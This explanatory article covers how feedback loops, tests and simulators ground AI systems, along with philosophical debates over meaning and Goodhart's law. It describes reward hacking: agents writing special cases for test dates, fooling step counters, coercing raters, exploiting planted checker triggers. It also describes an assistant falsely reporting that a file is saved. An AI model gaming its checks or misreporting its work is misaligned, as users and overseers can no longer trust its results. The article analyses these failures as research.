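# What feedback loops ground an AI system in: tools, tests, browser state and simulators

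## What do "grounding" and "feedback loop" mean?

In artificial intelligence, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system acts, something responds, and the response changes what the system does next or how its developers train it. For example, a chatbot sends a query to a search engine and writes its answer from the results, or a robot's control program practises walking in a physics simulation and gets a score for staying upright. Researchers use "grounding" more loosely, for whatever ties a system's words or internal states to something beyond them, such as the thing a word stands for, a document that supports a claim, or a spot on a screen. A feedback loop is a common remedy for a system that has learned only from text, and people tend to call the system "grounded" once it has one. Whether the label fits depends on what the loop connects the system to and which kind of tie the speaker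 means.

### From predicting text to acting

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that together turn an input into an output. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes its training, which starts with pretraining. The network receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token, P(next token | all earlier tokens). A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable in that context. The usual penalty is −log P of the right token, which is about 0.1 if the model gave that token 90% and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. After trillions of words, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then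 train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked to make a chatbot. The pretraining text already exists, so a bad prediction changes the weights but not the text.

Reinforcement learning replaces the known next token with a score. The model produces a whole response, or a whole series of actions, and a person or a program gives the attempt a number, called the reward. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. The goal is to find the model weights that maximise E[R(τ)], the average reward R over attempts τ that the model produces. A simple version of the update gives each attempt a multiplier equal to its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task and three pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.375, so the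 multiplier is +0.625 for every token in a passing program and −0.375 for every token in a failing one. The update doesn't take into account why a program passed or whether it was correct.

Researchers call a reward verifiable when a rule or program computes it, for instance by running tests or comparing an answer with a key. When the reward is based on human rankings, developers usually train a second model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and use that prediction as the reward.

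A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, carries them out, and adds the results to what the model reads before its next step. The program repeats this until the task ends or it reaches a resource limit. "Agent" in this technical sense means a model combined with tools and a loop, and does not imply that the system has desires or a mind.

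### The parts of a loop

Take a coding agent whose user wants it to repair an invoicing program that charges customers for thirty days in February. During training, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Action: the model emits an edit to a file and a command to run the tests.
2. Environment: the computer changes the file and runs the program against the tests.
3. Record: a log comes back, with 41 tests passed, one failed, and an error message. The record is whatever the loop gives the system to read, and it is much narrower than the environment. This log contains no invoices.
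4. Checker: when the agent has finished, a program turns the result into a score, say 1 if all 42 tests pass and 0 otherwise.
5. Weight update: the training program uses the score to make attempts of this kind more or less probable in future.

The user wants correct invoices. This is the target, the state of affairs the task should bring about, and it appears in none of the five steps. The loop is connected to the target only through a log and a score. These are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the target but can differ from it.

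Other systems fill the same places with different things.

| System | Action | Environment | Record | A typical checker in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with tools | A search query | A search engine and its index | Snippets and pages | A comparison with a known answer |
| Coding agent | An edit and a test command | A computer running the program | A test log | The test suite |
| Browser agent | A click or some typing | A browser and a website | A screenshot or the page's code | A script that inspects the site afterwards |
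| Simulator-trained robot | A motor command | A physics program | Simulated sensor values | A formula over simulated positions and speeds |

The checker and the system may have access to different facts. In a simulator, the formula can use the exact position of every object because the physics program stores it, while the robot's control program may have to estimate that position from simulated camera images. A developer can also score a coding agent with tests that the agent never sees.

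A loop can also run without a checker or a weight update, as it does in most products in daily use. For example, a chatbot reads its search results, and a coding agent reads its log. These results and logs are run-time feedback, which is any response the model reads while doing a task. Its effect ends with the task unless the surrounding program keeps notes for the next one. Training feedback is a score that a training program uses to change the weights, so it affects every later task.

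Talk of a model "learning from its environment" tends to blur the difference between feedback the model reads during a task and feedback used to update its weights. Each can occur without the other. An agent may read an error message and fix the bug, then meet the same bug the next day with the same weights. A model trained on scores from hidden tests may come to write better code without ever reading a test result. The difference matters for grounding because a log can support a particular statement, such as "all the tests passed", which anyone can check against the log. A weight update can't support a statement about the current task, but it can change how the model generally behaves, including whether it checks the log.

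### The dictionary and the octopus

The problem behind the word "grounding" is older than language models. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* posed it in 1990 for the symbolic AI of the time, which applied explicit rules to symbols based only on their shape. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads only to more strings and never to what any of them means. He calls this difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Codebreakers and scholars of dead languages have managed something close to it, but they start with a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, with no other language or experience to draw on. He argues that a purely symbolic program is in this same position, because its symbols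 have meaning only for the people who read them.

A dictionary is useless to a reader who knows none of its words, because each definition leads only to more unknown words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that this regress stops once the reader knows enough of the defining words. It then treats the dictionary as a network of words linked by their definitions to study how large that starting vocabulary has to be. The remaining problem is where those first words get their meaning.

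Harnad's own answer was to ground names in the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the mind keeps an analogue of that shape, which is enough to tell two horses apart. To call something a horse, the mind also needs a detector for the features that horses share and mules and donkeys lack. The name attaches to the detector's output. Once a few names are grounded this way, people can learn others from definitions. For example, someone who can pick out horses and tell young animals from old ones can learn "foal" from a dictionary.

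Defenders of symbolic AI replied that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. Many of them assumed that one could build the symbol system first and add a camera later. Harnad thought this skipped the hard part, because something would still have to find the horse in the picture. His objection still applies to a language model with a search tool, since the tool is also an added device and returns mostly more words.

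Language models turn tokens into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and transform them using operations learned in training rather than explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the symbol grounding problem still arises, because a network trained only on text has learned which tokens go together, and it is unclear how any of its vectors could be about dogs or rainstorms.

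Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised this worry in 2020 with a thought experiment, which Gubelmann (2024) retells in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* before disputing it. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, then cuts the line and answers A in B's place. This may fool A for a while. Then a bear attacks A, who asks for advice on fighting it off with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus gives itself away at this point because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. They hold that it has received only form, which they define as "any observable realization of language", and that meaning requires a link between language and something outside it.

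Gubelmann answers by adding two islanders, C and D, who have become expert at repelling bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. After eavesdropping on them for long enough, the octopus could send A sound advice without ever having encountered a stick. Most people would give poor advice in a bear attack, as Sahlgren and Carlsson had pointed out in 2021, but nobody infers from this that most people don't understand language.

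This seems right as far as the bear goes. Whether an answer is useful doesn't prove whether the system that gave it has had contact with sticks. The question of meaning remains, and Gubelmann separates it from the practical one. An engineering problem would remain even if theorists changed their minds, because the machine would still fail at the task. Gubelmann argues that the philosophical problem disappears once theorists stop picturing meaning as a mapping from words to objects and attend to the social norms that make a use of a word correct or incorrect. Other philosophers keep the mapping and argue that models inherit it. Millière and Buckner report one such view, from Mandelkern and Linzen, that a name in a model's output can refer to a thing because it continues a chain of usage that goes back to people who dealt with that thing.

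The octopus ends up inside a feedback loop, but that doesn't settle what it is in contact with. It sends a message, A acts on it, and A replies over the wire. If the octopus gives bad advice about the sticks, A's messages stop. This is a real consequence of the bear, but it reaches the octopus only as silence on the telegraph.

### Senses of "grounding"

People disagree about whether language models are grounded partly because they use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

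Referential grounding makes a word or an internal state about a particular thing in the world. The word "Paris" refers to the city in this way, and a map of Paris represents it. Sensorimotor grounding links a word or concept to perception and action. Someone who plays football, for example, links the word "football" to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. Harnad's proposal is of this kind. Relational grounding links words to other words, as "bachelor" links to "unmarried" and "male", and a model trained on text can learn such links. Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking the other person to repeat a garbled sentence. Epistemic grounding supports a statement with a source or body of knowledge. An early example is MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that searched a store of medical rules to suggest diagnoses for blood infections.

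Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, of these, only referential grounding escapes Harnad's merry-go-round. If a word is tied to a mental image, we still have to explain how the image comes to be about anything. The same question arises if the word is tied to other words, to another speaker's words or to a database entry. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose whole meaning may lie in the inferences they permit. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them that only referential grounding offers a way out, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. There is less agreement on what referential grounding requires. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) asks for a state that carries information about a thing and has acquired the function of doing so. It claims that a text-only model can meet these conditions, but Harnad thinks the argument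 misses the point.

This argument is about where meaning comes from, not how important each of the five is. A patient whose doctor consulted MYCIN needed its rules to be correct, whether or not its symbols meant anything to the program.

Work on robots tends to need several senses of "grounding" at once. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) describes grounding as mapping linguistic expressions to objects and actions in the physical world. For a kitchen robot, "the knife" may mean the one somebody used a minute ago to slice the bread, so to find it the robot needs a list of the objects in view, their positions, and a memory of the conversation. "Cook the potato" doesn't specify how or with what, so the robot has to know its user's habits already or ask.

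People who build software products usually mean something narrower. *Grounding AI Outputs to Verifiable Reality* (2026), from the trade publisher TDWI, defines a grounded output as one that a reader can trace to a source, check against reality or otherwise anchor outside the model's weights. The most common technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The booklet of a 2024 workshop at ESSLLI, a summer school on logic and language, accurately describes this as grounding the model "in the documents". It then suggests that a model connected to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, can count as grounded "in the real world". This overstates the case, because a knowledge graph consists of statements, which can be wrong or out of date as easily as those in a document. Retrieval-augmented generation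 and knowledge graphs both supply epistemic grounding.

"GUI grounding" uses the word in another sense. GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows and buttons of an ordinary program, and GUI grounding is the task of mapping an instruction to a place on the screen. The model receives a screenshot and the words "click the save button" and returns coordinates, perhaps 412 pixels across and 88 down. A checker can test whether that point lies inside the button. This resembles a small case of reference, since the words pick out an area of the screen, but the user cares about what happens after the click.

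A statement can be grounded in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model ends a task by writing "The file is saved." It has no access to the disk, and wrote this because conversations like this one tend to end that way. The words "the file" may still refer to the budget spreadsheet that the user has been discussing, just as they would if a colleague had written them. But no record supports the sentence, and it is false. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* makes the general point that a model can refer successfully and still produce a falsehood.

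If the assistant has a save command and the command returns "success", its claim that the spreadsheet is saved has epistemic grounding in a record. The claim can still mislead. The program might have written the spreadsheet to a temporary folder that the computer empties overnight. Or the user might have meant saved to the shared drive, which would be a failure of communicative grounding. A browser agent might show perfect GUI grounding by clicking the exact centre of the save button, yet the file would still be unsaved if a box asking for a file name remained open.

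The reverse case doesn't need a language model. A ten-line script can reopen the file, compare it byte by byte with the original and print "The file is saved." That check supports the sentence better than most chatbots could, but hardly anyone would say that the script has internal states about files, because the programmer supplied the meaning. Calling a system "grounded" therefore doesn't specify what it is grounded in or in which sense.

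## Can feedback make a model's internal states be about the world?

The ten-line script that checks a saved file has no states about files, because its programmer supplied all the meaning. The same may be true of a language model. Its internal states are patterns of numbers in the network, and one pattern may be strong whenever the text concerns rain. Engineers can use that pattern without deciding whether it is about rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can make it be about rain, however people interpret it. They don't claim that the model therefore has a mind, understands language or is conscious.

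### Information and selection

Their argument comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a mental state is about depends on its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains this notion of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection favoured hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. Learning can play the same role as natural selection within a single lifetime.

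The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information.
2. People who live in the world write the text that models learn from, so some states of a trained model carry information about the world.
3. Some training keeps states because they help the model to give accurate answers, and the accuracy of an answer depends on how the world is.
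4. So some states of language models refer to things in the world.

The first premise requires more than information because information is everywhere. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as Cojocariu points out, but nobody thinks they are about its age. Information alone also can't explain mistakes. In the encyclopedia's example, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. If a mental state meant whatever causes it, this one would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and the person would not be mistaken. A history of selection supplies a standard, because a state whose function is to signal cats is wrong when paper triggers it.

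The information in the second premise reaches the model through a long chain of people. Much of what people know reaches them the same way. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a model as a further link in such chains, though they grant that a text-only model depends on them completely, which no animal does.

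Coelho Mollo and Millière support the third premise mainly with fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. If human judges prefer an answer naming Canberra as the capital of Australia to one naming Sydney, the update makes the preferred answer more probable and strengthens the states that helped produce it. After many such comparisons, states that carry information about the world persist because they carry it. The model can still get some capitals wrong, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it. They make the same claim more tentatively for pretraining alone, chiefly in formal domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a network predict the next move.

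Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaningful states are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content. The reply works, but it also implies that acquiring referential grounding in their sense need not improve a system's answers. In one of their thought experiments, an untrained network happens to have exactly the same weights as a trained one. The two would answer every question alike, yet only the trained network's states would refer to anything, because this kind of grounding depends on a system's past.

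The conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on the 2026 post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière restate their case, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of a PID controller, a simple device that can hold an oven at a set temperature, so that it behaves successfully. Either the controller has states about the oven, or selection for useful information isn't enough to make states be about the world. A teleosemanticist can accept the first option, since the theory doesn't require a system to be clever, but then having states "about the world" doesn't set a system apart by much.

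### What reading and training each supply

Run-time feedback supplies information. When a weather service returns "14°C, rain", the network's activity differs from what another reading would have produced. Information about the weather also reaches the model in far fewer steps than it did through old text. But the weights stay the same, so reading the record gives no state a new function. The model can use the record only because earlier training kept states that are good at extracting information from this kind of text.

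Training feedback selects among a model's internal states. Scores from hidden tests determine which states grow stronger, even though the scores are never part of the model's input. A score can only favour states that already carry some information about programs, just as natural selection can only favour variants that exist.

Robots show the same division. SayCan (2022) used a language model to break a spoken request into steps, which a separate controller carried out. Its developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body added nothing to what the model's states refer to. They take a different view of recent vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train one model on images, language, the robot's bodily position and its actions. At least some of the states in such a model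 persist because they help it choose actions that bring about a particular result.

Training may not be the only source of selection. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. In a 2025 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the network may be performing a kind of optimisation as it reads, favouring patterns of activity that suit the task. If so, a coding agent might go through a brief selection process as it reads a series of failed test logs. Any function that a state gained this way would disappear with the input. The evidence they cite comes from networks trained on sequence prediction, so extending the idea to agents reading logs is conjecture.

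### Flies, pellets and test suites

Even if training is a form of selection, it may not settle what a state means. A frog shoots out its tongue when certain cells in its eye respond to a passing fly, and it does the same for a small dark pellet. This response helped frogs eat and leave offspring, but evolution might have kept it because it signals flies, food, or small dark moving things. All three explanations fit the same history, since the small dark things that moved past frogs were mostly flies, and flies were food. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the state means "fly" or "food", but correct if it means "small dark moving thing", even though it gets no food.

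Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga uses the example of a dragonfly hunting mosquitoes to identify two sources of the problem. One is the chain of causes. A mosquito reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the dragonfly's retina, and the pattern makes cells fire, so the dragonfly's internal state could be about any of these. The other is that a single thing has many properties. The mosquito is small, nutritious and not poisonous, and each of these properties helped the dragonfly's ancestors survive.

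Artiga writes about animals and makes no claim about coding agents, but the same problem seems to arise for the agent that repairs the invoicing program. Training might have left the agent with an internal state that grows stronger when a draft looks right and that prompts it to submit. Training would have kept this state because the programs it favoured passed their tests. The state could mean "correct program" or "passes the tests". The equivalent of the pellet would be a program that gives the right February bill only for the dates in the test file.

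In one respect the agent's case is worse than the frog's, because training rewards a fake repair as much as a real one, while a frog gets no nourishment from a pellet. Artiga also notes that pellets were absent from the environment in which the frog's response evolved. Wrong programs that pass the tests, however, can appear throughout training, and rewarding them strengthens the internal states that produced them.

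Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at a state's consumer, the part of the system that uses it. In the frog, this is the machinery that aims the tongue, and it succeeded in the past when there was prey where the tongue landed. Artiga accepts that this rules out the pattern of light, because once the cells have fired, the light makes no further difference to whether the frog eats. He doesn't think it separates "fly" from "nutritious thing", since both explain why the frog got fed. In the coding agent, the consumer would be whatever part of the network controls when to submit. If the test score is the only reward, its past successes were passing programs, and correctness mattered only because it helped programs to pass. A defender of "correct program" could say that most of them passed because they were correct, but this would at best make "correct program" as good an interpretation as "program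 that passes". If developers also trained on customers' complaints about wrong bills, the case for "correct program" would be stronger, because a wrong program that passed would then be penalized.

Karen Neander instead asks which features the mechanism that produces the state responds to. The frog's cells respond to small dark moving things, so this is what their firing means, and the frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly. On this approach, the coding agent's state would mean whatever features of the code trigger it, such as a tidy date calculation or a close match to the wording of the task, rather than "correct program" or "passes the tests".

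Fred Dretske started from a strict notion of information, in which a signal R indicates a condition C only if P(C | R) = 1, given certain background conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but it no longer does if squirrels start ringing doorbells too. In this sense, a passing test run indicates a correct program only if no incorrect program passes.

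Dretske's own puzzle concerned ocean bacteria with internal magnets that guide them down to mud containing little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their death. The magnets' function may be to indicate safe mud or only the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske proposed that a creature's internal states have determinate content if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because no fixed list of signals then fits its history. For a coding agent, this suggests training against a changing supply of checks, such as newly written tests and user reports, which have little in common except that correct programs satisfy them. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the creature dies, which completes the list. The objection applies at least as well to a model, because training also stops, and an internal state could still mean "passes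 every check used in training" however many checks there were.

Another response is that the state represents every candidate at once. Artiga rejects this because the resulting content is far from anything that scientists or ordinary people would attribute to an animal. The response is no more plausible for the agent, whose state would mean something like "correct, passing, tidy program that resembles earlier ones" and would therefore be in error when the program was correct but untidy.

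Coelho Mollo and Millière are less worried about determinacy, and in their 2025 draft they call such concerns misguided once a theory of content is treated as a scientific explanation. In their 2026 post, they say such a theory should explain errors and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. That suggests giving an agent a test with a wrong expected answer and checking whether the state follows the test or the user's instructions. The result would be useful, but it couldn't settle the state's meaning by itself. On Millikan's view, frogs that snap at pellets are still making a mistake. Similarly, an agent that games its tests may have a state that means "correct program" but is activated in error. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states may match no human concept, in which case neither "correct program" nor "passes the tests" would be right.

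### Borrowed standards

Cojocariu agrees that training is a form of selection but thinks it selects for the wrong thing. A frog whose cells respond to shadows goes hungry, so the frog's own interactions with the world determine which responses survive. Fine-tuning instead selects for text that human raters approve of. The raters are in contact with the world, but the model receives only their verdicts, so its selection history "borrows its world-connection" from them. The encyclopedia's account of teleosemantics strengthens this objection. The theory is supposed to explain how content arises from processes that don't already involve content, and a rater's judgement does involve it.

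Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how a state came to have content is a separate question from whether it has any. Dog breeding supports this distinction. People deliberately bred pointers to find game birds, yet if any animal's response to a scent is about a bird, a pointer's is. The objection also applies differently when a test run or a robot's fall determines the reward. No rater has to approve the output, but the standard still comes from whoever wrote the tests or the scoring formula.

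Cojocariu's second objection is that a state can have causes in the world without being coupled to it. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is gone. A model's states about fire exist because people encountered fires, but no fire controls those states now. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a deadly near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until the settlers' writing enters its training data.

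Run-time feedback answers part of this. If the settlers connect the model to the airlock's pressure gauge, its states will depend on present conditions on Mars without new training. A stuck gauge would mislead it, just as a damaged retina would mislead a frog. Cojocariu would not be satisfied, because he thinks grounding begins with an organism's own experience, built up over repeated encounters, and that language only coordinates with that experience later. Neither a camera nor a better reward would supply such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think content requires experience, so no improvement in the feedback could settle this part of the dispute.

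Harnad set a different condition in December 2025, that a system must learn categories by sensorimotor trial and error. It has to act on things, sort them and find out from the consequences whether it sorted them correctly. A word like "apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. Not every word needs direct grounding. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader must already know one of the words to learn the other. A minimal grounding set is the smallest set of words that breaks every such circle, and Harnad puts its size at around 1,000 words.

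On Harnad's account, a robot that practises picking fruit has the right kind of feedback loop, but a chatbot with a search tool doesn't. A coding agent in training falls between them because it learns from the consequences of its actions but works only with text. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a sensory state needs both information and selection before it can be about apples, and Harnad's trial and error is one good way to provide the selection. They and Harnad still disagree about whether the consequences have to reach the system through a body.

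Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argued in 2025 that language models circumvent the grounding problem, rather than solving it, by working with material to which people have already given meaning. This would explain how a model could be useful even if its states referred to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière can again reply that a model's dependence on people for content doesn't show that it lacks content. Circumvention also seems to describe a chatbot answering from old text better than an agent whose program has just crashed. People chose the wording of the error message, but nobody had established that this program would crash.

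If meaning lies in the social norms for using words, as Gubelmann holds, there is no grounding problem. Feedback would then matter because it corrects misuse of words, and it would not need to connect them to objects. This may be right about public language, but Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with internal states, and the frog's eye follows no social norms. If the frog can be wrong about a pellet, not all content depends on social norms. Gubelmann's view fits best with denying that the frog's state has any content, as some philosophers of mind do on other grounds.

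### What bears the content in an agent?

All of this assumes that content belongs to states of the network, but an agent also has other parts, such as the surrounding program, a file of notes and sometimes a separate planning module. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the base model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning module or a tool-using loop that runs over time. They leave the question open and suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

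The base model has the clearest history of selection, but its weights contain no information about whether today's invoicing program works. That information comes from the test log and is present in the network only as temporary activity. This is not a serious problem for the two-condition account, because a temporary state could carry information about the current program and still get its function from past training. Similarly, the frog's cells fire now because of the fly in front of it, but evolution favoured cells of that kind long ago.

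The notes are harder to classify. A line such as "February bug fixed, all 42 tests pass" carries information, and the agent's later steps rely on it. If a programmer designed the format, the line gets its function from the programmer's intentions, much as a shopping list gets its function from its writer's. If developers trained the model together with its notes and rewarded the result of the whole task, the model's way of writing notes has a selection history too, and the notes might carry information in a form that no programmer chose.

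Some tasks also last longer than any state of the network. An agent may work for an hour, write a summary, clear its input and start again from the summary. None of the network's activity survives the break, and the summary has no effect until a model reads it. If anything keeps track of the program throughout the task, it is the whole loop of recording a result, reading it back and correcting it when the next log arrives. Developers can even replace the model halfway through. The new model would read the same summary, but because it was trained differently, a state that meant "passes the tests" in the first model might correspond to one that means "correct program" in the second.

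## When does a feedback signal track the goal, and when only a proxy for it?

An agent's user mainly needs to know how likely a program that passes the tests is to be correct. Philosophers may disagree about whether the agent's internal state means "correct program" or "passes the tests", but that question is less practical. One proposal for making scores more trustworthy is to base them on what happens after the system acts, instead of on what people think of its plan.

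### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates a fitness plan or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. An agent trained on these ratings learns what the expert expects to work, and it can't discover a strategy that experts undervalue. Silver and Sutton want "grounded rewards", which come from the environment. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's could be the pupil's exam results, and an agent working on global warming could learn from measured carbon dioxide levels.

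People can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good. An expert who rates only the recipe is predicting the result. The difference is whether the judgement comes before or after the result, so a machine's score can also be a prediction. Silver and Sutton count a material's tensile strength in a simulator as a grounded signal, but the simulator calculates it from its programmers' beliefs about the material, which seems closer to rating the recipe.

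Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that when a reward measures consequences, an agent could still raise the measurement without achieving the goal. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it is a Spanish exam result, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. If it is the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to respond positively.

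Silver and Sutton propose a partial answer in which the reward function is itself a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction adjusts it over time. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming those goals, and they accept that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes replies that choosing among combinations of signals won't help if an agent can exploit every combination, and satisfaction is one more signal to exploit. He adds in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that developers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language, so he expects agents that follow the letter of an instruction to become a serious problem again.

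Byrnes makes two claims here that need different support. A step count isn't the same as fitness, whatever the agent is like, but whether an agent would ever use the paint shaker depends on how capable it is and what it has learned. Byrnes thinks developers can handle such cases for now by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again, but he expects this to fail once agents can plan around it.

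Grounded rewards still have an advantage that his objection doesn't remove. Going for a walk changes the step count, but it doesn't change the rating an expert gave the plan last week. How useful a grounded reward is depends on how often it is wrong.

### What a pass is worth

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple notation for the difference between a target and a proxy. Let s be a state of affairs, such as a finished invoicing program. The target G(s) is the true value of s to the user. Because nobody can act on G directly, people measure a proxy M(s) and keep the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. The proxy tracks the target if those states also have high G.

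For a test suite, both functions can be 1 or 0. G is 1 if the program is correct, and M is 1 if it passes. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts is correct, that every correct attempt passes, and that a share f of the wrong ones passes too. Then

P(correct given pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

It is easiest to follow this with 1,000 attempts.

| Situation | p | f | Correct attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | P(correct given pass) |
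|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 0.10 | 0.05 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| Harder task | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| Ordinary task after training has raised f | 0.10 | 0.50 | 100 | 450 | 18% |

The tests catch wrong programs just as reliably on the harder task, but there are so many more wrong programs that the ones that pass outnumber the correct ones. Doctors meet the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. In the last row, the tests themselves are less informative. A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by 1/f, which is 20 when f is 0.05 but only 2 when f is 0.5.

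Real checkers also reject some correct attempts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors and finds that rule-based checkers for mathematical answers mostly err this way, for example by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format. On one benchmark, such a checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If a checker never accepts wrong answers, a pass guarantees correctness however hard the task is. But "correct" here means that the final answer matches the key. If the target is sound reasoning, a correct answer reached by luck is a false positive, so the same checker can be reliable for judging answers but unreliable for judging reasoning.

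The formula also applies without any training, when a user keeps asking a model for new programs until one passes. The chance that this program is correct is still p / (p + (1 − p)f), and allowing more retries doesn't raise it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that false positives therefore cap the accuracy of this method. On two sets of programming problems, they found that weaker models also had higher false-positive rates, so both a lower p and a higher f made their passing programs less likely to be correct.

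### Why the same check stops being informative

f can differ between models even when the tests are the same, because it is an average over the wrong attempts that a particular model makes. A fixed test suite normally either always accepts a given wrong program or always rejects it. If a model starts to write more of the wrong programs that the suite accepts, f goes up without any change to the tests.

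Training on the test result pushes in this direction because it rewards every program that passes. If training on the ordinary task in the table makes all passing attempts more probable in the same proportion, the 100 correct programs and the 45 wrong ones that pass come to make up almost everything the model writes, in the same ratio as before. The model is then right 69% of the time instead of 10%, but almost every wrong program it still writes also passes, so f is close to 1. Before training, a pass raised the probability that a program was correct from 10% to 69%, but now the probability is already 69% without running the test, and a pass leaves it there.

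The 18% in the table is for a worse outcome, in which the share of correct programs stays at 10% while more of the wrong ones use a shortcut. This could happen if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, or if it works on many tasks. An agent that learns to write special cases for whichever dates appear in the test file has a shortcut that is both easier to learn and usable on many tasks.

Even at 18%, training may go well if the false passes are random. The average reward in that case is 0.55, so in the simple version of the update each correct program gets a multiplier of +0.45. A wrong program gets +0.45 half the time and −0.55 the other half, which averages −0.05. Training still favours the correct programs, only more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the general condition that correct attempts must pass at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the rates are equal, the model doesn't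 improve, and if wrong attempts pass at the higher rate, it gets worse. But this analysis assumes that errors are random, and a wrong program that passes every time always gets the same +0.45 as a correct one.

Gupta and Joshi collect experiments that support the distinction. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the flips. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a second experiment, researchers planted a flaw, triggered by "python", in the checker for some arithmetic tasks. The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The model didn't learn to exploit another trigger that worked only half the time.

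Repeatable errors don't always spread, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on a weak test suite that people use, and the rate of false positives did not grow over 400 steps. The weak suite inflated the training score by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on stricter tests that the models hadn't trained on. Most of the wrong programs that passed seem to be mistakes the models were already making before training. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. Developers therefore have to measure whether f rises during training, and an audit of the untrained model's outputs can miss a rise.

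### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now the usual name for a proxy ceasing to track its target when someone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy M is the goal G plus noise, choosing the state with the highest M favours lucky states as well as good ones. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, a state that scores 3 on the proxy is worth 1.5 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Any imperfect measure has this problem, but it is the easiest Goodhart problem to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy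 the proxy is can discount the score, for example by counting a pass as 69% instead of 100%.

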